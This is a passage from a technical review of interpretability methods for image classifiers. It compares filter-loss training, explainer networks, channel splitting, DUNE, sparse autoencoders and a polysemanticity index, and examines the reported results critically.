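These results are a poor guide to what happens when a method acts only near the output. The interpretable networks are more selective than mask-only ones, yet attacks fooled them slightly more easily than they fooled ordinary networks. Samanta and colleagues' class blocks also make features more class-specific, but they improved accuracy under random pixel noise, where the companion study's results would suggest no benefit or some harm. Both methods change more than the selectivity index, so their effects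 on robustness could have other causes.

### Deleting the selective filters

If selective filters aren't needed, deleting them from a trained network should do little damage. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tested this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), using ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 has four groups of blocks, which they call modules 4 to 7, with module 7 nearest the output. In one module at a time, they set more and more channels to zero, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from zeroing channels in random order.

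Deleting the most selective channels hurt accuracy less than deleting random ones in modules 4, 5 and 6, but more in module 7. Module 7 is the relevant comparison because the filter loss applies to layers near the output. The selective channels in that module do help the network answer correctly.

Overall accuracy can also understate how much a selective filter matters. If a filter is useful for only one of 1,000 equally common classes, deleting it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network gets every image of that class wrong. Deleting a filter that helps with a hundred classes can lower overall accuracy far more.

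Measuring accuracy for each class separately avoids this problem. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) did this for an audio model after deleting neurons specific to certain classes. On emotional speech, the deletions lowered accuracy for anger and happiness, with only minor changes for the other emotions. On music genres, deleting random neurons had no effect. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that an image network trained with gates could no longer recognise planes without its plane filters.

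### Selectivity at the start of training

Why do networks learn selective filters in the earlier modules if these filters matter so little? Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity throughout training and found that it rose sharply in every module within the first few thousand batches. Over the next few epochs, it fell in modules 4 to 6 but stayed high in module 7. Average selectivity ended at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7.

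The early rise in selectivity mattered. Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity in modules 4 to 6 with α = −20, a very strong setting. The network learned significantly worse when they did this from the start, but did about as well as an ordinary network when they waited until after the first epoch. A network with selectivity suppressed for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20.

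They suggest that selective filters act as a crude shortcut early in training. The early and late layers respond to images in similar ways then, so late layers could use class information that the skip connections pass along. The network may need the shortcut less as it learns better solutions. This is speculation, and they write that the mechanism remains unknown.

In the same study, raising selectivity in all four modules during either the first epoch or the first four lowered accuracy. This counts against the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that filters with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier, but it isn't a direct test, because a selective filter need not have a clear meaning.

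Weakly lowering selectivity in modules 4 to 6, with α = −1, made little difference, so the 2-point gain that Leavitt and Morcos found on Tiny ImageNet may not extend to a larger network and dataset.

### Why did the interpretable CNN gain accuracy?

Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain why the interpretable networks did better on six animals:

| | Leavitt and Morcos | Zhang and colleagues |
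|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 or 200 | 6 or 30 |
| Layers with the extra loss | All convolutional layers, or three of them | Top two convolutional layers |
| Starting weights | Random | Mostly pretrained on ImageNet |
| What the loss measures | Average activation for each class | Fit of each map to the templates |
| Other changes | None | Mask and an extra layer |
| Runs for each setting | 20 | Not reported |

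Having too few filters per class probably isn't the main reason. More classes leave fewer filters for each, but CIFAR-10's ten classes would still get about 51 each in a layer of 512, and raising selectivity also hurt the VGG16 there.

Pretraining may explain why the interpretable networks weren't harmed. Their lower layers had already learned useful patterns, and the filter loss applied only to the layers above. Ranadive and colleagues also found that changing selectivity does less harm after the first epoch, although they tested this by lowering it in modules 4 to 6. But pretraining doesn't explain why accuracy went up, because the ordinary networks were pretrained too.

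The extra layer and the mask are more plausible sources of the gain than the loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't test them without the loss on six animals, so the loss may have contributed nothing or lowered accuracy.

The reported figures give some reason to doubt that selectivity explains the drop in errors. Under both classification losses, adding the filter loss produced a smaller relative rise in selectivity in VGG-S than in the other two VGG networks. Yet the interpretable VGG-S had the largest percentage drop in errors compared with its ordinary version. If selectivity were responsible, we would expect the opposite pattern. Three networks are too few to settle the matter, and VGG-S may have had more room to improve than VGG-16.

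The best defence of the filter loss is that it acts in layers where selectivity is already high and the network depends on that selectivity. Other methods of making filters near the output class-specific have also done little harm. For instance, the gates introduced by Liang and colleagues barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, perhaps because they let classes share filters.

Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, changed only selectivity and repeated each experiment 20 times. Accuracy fell when they raised selectivity near the output. Their evidence is stronger on the narrow question of whether selectivity itself improves accuracy. It probably doesn't, so the interpretable networks' gain needs another explanation.

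Selective filters can still be useful for understanding a network. Meta AI (2020), in a post about the selectivity studies, argues that if networks can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers shouldn't try to understand them by focusing on cat neurons. This is a good warning about searching ordinary networks for such neurons, but it applies less to a network trained to have them, which may well rely on them, as deleting the plane filters showed. Someone who needs readable filters might also accept a small loss of accuracy.

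### Responding to one class is not the same as responding to one part

The selectivity index depends on how strongly a filter fires for each class, but not on where it fires. On a 14 × 14 map, a single peak of 98 and an even activation of 0.5 both average 0.5, so they contribute equally to the index. The filter loss differs greatly between the two because it also has a spatial term, which rewards a single compact peak.

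A filter can have either property without the other:

| What the filter responds to | One class? | One part? |
|---|---|---|
| The head of a cat | Yes | Yes |
| A cat's head in some photographs and its tail in others | Yes | No |
| The heads of all six animals | No | Yes |
| Fur anywhere on any animal | No | No |

The selectivity studies therefore test only the inter-category half of the filter loss. They don't show that a network would lose accuracy if each filter responded to one part that several classes could share. A filter for the heads of all six animals would have a low selectivity index, but a person could easily name what it detects.

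The loss has separate spatial and inter-category terms, so researchers could train networks with neither term, with each one alone, and with both. If the spatial term left accuracy unchanged and the inter-category term lowered it, letting classes share part filters would be the better design. The test would have to leave out the mask, which also affects where filters peak, and use the exact loss, because the simplified gradient mixes the two terms' effects.

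Existing work doesn't separate the effects of part matching and selectivity. The full method of Zhang and colleagues changed both at once. Liang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues ran tests on several classes, but those tests couldn't show which part a filter followed.

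## Can filters be made readable after training instead?

Researchers can separate the mixed filters of an already trained network without changing its behaviour, instead of training a new network with the filter loss. The group that proposed the filter loss trained a second network to translate the first one's features into parts, but the translation loses information. Two more recent methods divide a filter's incoming weights among several new units, whose outputs combine to give the original activation. The new units are easier to name than the filter, but later layers still receive only the combined signal.

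### A second network that explains the first

Zhang and colleagues call the finished classifier the performer and the second network the explainer. The explainer receives the same feature maps as the performer's top convolutional layer and sends them down two tracks. The interpretable track has two convolutional layers with the filter loss and masks of the interpretable CNN. The ordinary track has one convolutional layer with neither, and carries textures and anything else that part filters can't represent. After rescaling the channels to the same average size, the explainer combines the tracks:

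output = p · (interpretable track) + (1 − p) · (ordinary track)

Here p is a single number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. A decoder then tries to reproduce the activations of the performer's first two fully connected layers from this output. The training loss is

Loss = reconstruction error − η · log p + filter loss

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the decoder's activations and the performer's, and η is a constant. The value of −log p falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the middle term pushes the explainer to rely on its part filters. The reconstruction error usually keeps p from rising too far, because part filters alone can't fully reconstruct the performer's activations.

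In 2018 the group wrote that this training uses no labels of any kind. But the simplified gradient of the filter loss depends on categories, so training an explainer for several animals requires either category labels or the performer's predictions. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) claim only that they used no labels for parts or textures in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)*.

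The explainer's filters have much steadier peaks than the performer's. Location instability in the performers ranges from 0.128 to 0.150. The next table gives the explainer's score first and that of an interpretable CNN of the same type second (lower is better):

| Network | One VOC animal | Birds | Six VOC animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.096 / 0.088 | 0.091 / 0.070 | – |
| VGG-M | 0.097 / 0.088 | 0.082 / 0.065 | 0.097 / 0.083 |
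| VGG-S | 0.094 / 0.089 | 0.070 / 0.073 | 0.107 / 0.078 |
| VGG-16 | 0.090 / 0.096 | 0.049 / 0.076 | 0.109 / 0.073 |

The interpretable CNN is steadier in eight of the eleven cases, including all three with six animals. The papers on the explainer don't make this comparison, but the scores come from the same research group and use the same datasets and measure. The steadier peaks may come mostly from the masks, as they may in the top layer of the interpretable CNN.

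### What the translation loses

To find out how much information the explainer loses, Zhang and colleagues fed its reconstructed activations back into the performer and let the performer finish the classification. These are the error rates in per cent for the performer, the performer with reconstructed activations, and the interpretable CNN:

| Network | One VOC animal | Birds | Six VOC animals |
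|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6 / 8.2 / 6.1 | 4.4 / 11.0 / 4.7 | – |
| VGG-M | 3.2 / 8.6 / 5.8 | 2.7 / 6.8 / 4.0 | 6.1 / 6.6 / 3.8 |
| VGG-S | 2.3 / 11.0 / 4.5 | 2.8 / 8.5 / 4.2 | 6.0 / 7.0 / 3.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1.3 / 6.1 / 4.6 | 1.1 / 6.0 / 3.5 | 2.0 / 2.2 / 1.5 |

The main text of the 2018 paper gives only the six-animal results, where the loss in accuracy is small. The single-animal results, in the appendix, are much worse. In VGG-16, the error rate more than quadruples on the VOC animals and more than quintuples on birds. One possible reason is that the group estimated the channel sizes for rescaling these networks only from pictures of the target animal, which may distort the reconstruction of other pictures.

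The performer can still classify images on its own, so adding an explainer doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the explainer's higher error rates show that its features leave out information the performer uses. Training the explainer to classify, instead of to reproduce the performer, reduced the error on birds to 0.9%. Its structure can therefore hold enough information, but an explainer trained that way no longer explains the performer.

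The bird explainer for VGG-16 has a p of 0.96. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that object parts can represent about 96% of the performer's feature information, with textures and noise making up the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the fivefold rise in errors. p is a share of activation size, and the loss pushes it up directly. It doesn't measure how much the classifier's answer depends on each track, or whether the filters in the interpretable track represent parts. Switching off the ordinary track and counting the errors would be a better test.

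(For the VOC networks, the main text and the extended abstract both swap the p values for one animal and for several. They list a value for an AlexNet trained on several animals, which the group never trained. With the columns in the appendix's order, p averages between 0.71 and 0.90 for single animals.)

### Splitting one channel into three

Hesse and colleagues avoid the reconstruction error by reusing the network's own weights. Their method looks for a channel that serves two unrelated classes, such as the ResNet-50 channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers, and splits it as follows:

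1. For each class, measure every channel's share of the class score, by multiplying its activation by the score's gradient. A channel is relevant to a class if its share is above 3% in more than 75% of that class's training images.
2. Keep the channels that are relevant to two classes and have a cosine similarity below 0.5 between the two classes' contributions from the layer below.
3. Make three copies of the channel. In the clock copy, delete the weights from inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers. In the cauliflower copy, delete those that matter mainly for clocks. In the third copy, keep only the weights that neither class can claim.
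4. Add the first two copies and subtract the third, which would otherwise count twice.

Suppose the channel has four inputs, and a photograph of a clock produces these contributions:

| Input | Mainly for | Original | Clock copy | Cauliflower copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clocks | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark frame | Clocks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| White florets | Cauliflowers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
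| Bright patches | Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The result is 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, the same as before the split, so the network's answers don't change.

Hesse and colleagues tested this on all the polysemantic channels that they found in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-50, using images that the method hadn't seen. On images of the first class, the matching copy's activation averaged 114% of the original channel's, and the other copy's averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were 125% and −21%. The third copy averaged close to zero. (In each case the shares should add up to 100%, but they come to 105% and 104%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

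The copies clearly separate the two classes, but this tests class selectivity, and the method chooses which weights to delete by comparing those same classes. Hesse and colleagues support the names with pictures for only the clock and cauliflower channel. They generated images that strongly activate each copy, and some cauliflower patterns still appeared faintly in the image for the clock copy.

The method also misses some mixtures. It never considers a filter that fires for both a cat's head and its leg, because both parts belong to one class. Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, but they checked the 0.5 cut-off against WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that nearly all pairs of classes below it were unrelated.

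### DUNE

Hesse also worked on a successor that needs no labels and allows any number of concepts. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split a unit in five steps:

1. Pass a large set of unlabelled images through the network and note the positions where the unit fires most strongly.
2. At each of these positions, multiply every input by its weight. This gives a list of contributions from the layer below. Rescale the lists to the same length, so that only their proportions matter.
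3. Group similar lists with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups from the data.
4. Create one subunit for each group. If an input matters clearly more to one group than to the rest, give its whole weight to that group's subunit. If a few groups are clearly ahead, split the weight among them, and if none are, split it equally among all.
5. Add the subunits' outputs before the activation function.

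In the clock example, the clock subunit would get the digits, the dark frame and half of the bright patches, and output 9. The cauliflower subunit would get the other half of the patches and output 1. The two outputs again add up to 10, with no third copy to subtract. Because the lists come from positions in images instead of classes, DUNE could also separate a cat's head from its leg if the two activate different inputs.

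The sum is exact however the weights are divided, even at random, so exactness alone doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore also tested random divisions, which did substantially worse on all three of their main measures of readability.

### What sparse autoencoders lose

The most common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a combination of units, so the method can find concepts spread over several filters. But the rebuilt activations only approximate the originals.

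Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They turned its 768 units into about eight times as many. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the original activations that the rebuilt ones reproduce. Coherence is the similarity between the images that most activate a unit, and predictability is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of one named concept. All values are percentages:

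| Method | Fidelity | Classification accuracy | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 100 | 84.3 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DUNE | 100 | 84.3 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 90.3 | 82.9 | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 84.8 | 81.3 | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 99.97 | 84.3 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 47.8 | 77.6 | 19.3 | 10.8 |

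The two autoencoders with the most predictable features fail to reproduce 10% to 15% of the variation and lower accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points. The JumpReLU version loses almost nothing, but its features are less readable than the original units. DUNE does best on both measures of readability, though its lead in predictability is small.

A correlation of 34% is still low, so even after the split, one concept accounts for only a small part of when and how strongly a typical subunit fires. Coherence has the same weakness as the clarity score, because it depends only on a unit's strongest images (here the top 100).

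Bağcı and colleagues also used three vision-language models, not people, as judges. The models saw the top images of two units and chose the more coherent set. DUNE's units won 67% of these comparisons and the original units 43%. Semi-NMF, an older technique that describes activations as sums of learned directions, won 78% but reproduces only 57% of the variation.

Another experiment tested whether changing the subunits changes a model's output. The researchers took a model that writes image captions, found the subunits that contributed most to its answer that a picture contained an object, such as a cake, and suppressed them. They then checked whether the new caption left out the cake and kept the other objects. Across 37 kinds of object, the best setting scored 0.39 for the share of targets removed multiplied by the share of other objects kept, which is about what removing 62% and keeping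 62% would give. DUNE kept more of the other objects than the autoencoders did at several rates of removal. Its subunits do affect the output, but suppressing them does not reliably remove only the target. In one example, the new caption replaced the dog with a bird.

DUNE currently handles only fully connected layers and filters one position wide, so it can't split the 3 × 3 filters of a VGG network. It also treats each unit separately, so several units can produce a subunit for the same concept. Subunit outputs can be negative and cancel each other out. If a unit is inactive on a picture of a chair, one subunit might output 5 and another −5, and a person who looked at only the first would think it had detected something.

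### Measuring how mixed a filter is

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a score for identifying which filters need splitting. Gupta and Kumar take the 50 image patches that most activate a channel, use CLIP to turn each into a list of numbers, and sort the patches into two to five clusters. They then measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the images' class labels, and how much better each cluster fits its best text description than the next best.

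Even random data can form clusters, so Gupta and Kumar compare each of the three results with 20 randomised versions. They convert each difference to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiply the three values to get a channel's score. A channel at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. In the last group of layers of a ResNet-50, a real channel scores higher than a random baseline 98.7% of the time. Channels there also score higher than those in the previous group, which suggests that mixtures with nameable components are more common near the output.

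The calibration for cluster separation has a serious problem. The paper describes the random baseline as rotating all the patches' vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The clusters would be as well separated as before, so every channel should score about 0.5. But Gupta and Kumar report that this component distinguishes real channels from the baseline perfectly, so their experiment probably used a different baseline. The text component is also flawed, because it rewards clusters that are easy to name without checking that they have different names.

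Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters cause the activation in ten high-scoring channels by replacing the most activating patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, measured relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from an unrelated channel lowered it, and placing the new patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

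A patch from the channel's other cluster also lowered the activation. Gupta and Kumar count this as support because it shows that the channel distinguishes between the two patterns. But a polysemantic channel should respond to both, and all of these patches were among the 50 that activated it most strongly. The activation may have dropped because a piece of foliage activates the channel less when columns surround it. In that case, the test measures both what the channel detects and how well the patch fits the picture.

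Gupta and Kumar suggest in their conclusion that the index could serve as a regulariser, a term in the training loss that discourages polysemantic filters. The index, now measured after training, would then become an alternative to the filter loss, but they didn't try this. One obstacle is that selecting and clustering the top patches involves abrupt choices, which give no smooth gradient. Another is that a low score doesn't mean a filter is readable. A filter whose patches have nothing in common also scores low, because its clusters match no class or description, so a network could reduce the penalty by making its filters less coherent.

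The channel ranking is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original order, where 1 means an identical order. Switching to another text model gives a correlation of 0.21 for the text component.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Filter loss and mask | Explainer | Splitting the weights | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the classifier | New weights and an extra layer | None | Same answers, more units in one layer | None |
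| What needs training | The classifier | A second network | Nothing | A second network |
| Effect on accuracy | Lower for one animal, higher for several | None, but reconstructed features do worse | None | None, but rebuilt activations usually do worse |
| Units to inspect | 512 in the top layer of a VGG | Another 512 for a VGG | Three per split channel, or about 6,100 for DINOv2 with DUNE | About 6,100 for DINOv2 at the same size |
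| What the explanation describes | The new network | An approximation of the original | The original | An approximation of the original |

Zhang and colleagues themselves favour explaining a finished network over training an interpretable one. They argue that most existing networks were trained without regard to interpretability, and that an explainer avoids the choice between readable features and accuracy. The first argument is convincing, since someone who must account for a deployed classifier's decisions can't do so by studying a replacement. The second is weaker, because the explainer preserves the classifier's accuracy but its part filters show a version of the features that makes more mistakes than the classifier does.

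Splitting the weights avoids that loss of accuracy, but it separates the signals only for the person inspecting the network. The clock and cauliflower subunits still feed into the same sum, so the next layer can't use that channel to distinguish a clock from a cauliflower. If the mixture causes errors, they remain. In a network trained with the filter loss, the later layers receive separated signals to the extent that training succeeds. Someone building a new classifier may accept lower accuracy if they want its decisions to depend on nameable parts.

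The number of units also affects how easy they are to read. DUNE's roughly 6,100 subunits are too many to name by hand, and many respond to each image because they aren't sparse. An autoencoder of the same size activates only a few features at a time, which makes a single decision easier to read even if the description is less accurate. The filter loss adds no units beyond its extra layer, but many of its filters represent the same part.

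No study appears to have compared the filter loss directly with channel splitting, DUNE or sparse autoencoders. The closest evidence is the location scores for the explainer and the interpretable CNN, which mostly favour making filters readable during training. A fair test would start from one pretrained network, fine-tune it with and without the filter loss, and then split the channels of the version tuned without it. Outside raters could name the resulting units without knowing which version they came from, and researchers could switch off the units for one part to see how the network's answers change.

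The two routes can also be combined. Channel splitting deletes whole inputs, so it should in principle work on the 3 × 3 filters of an interpretable CNN. If it found many channels to split there, that would mean the filter loss had left many mixtures of classes in place.
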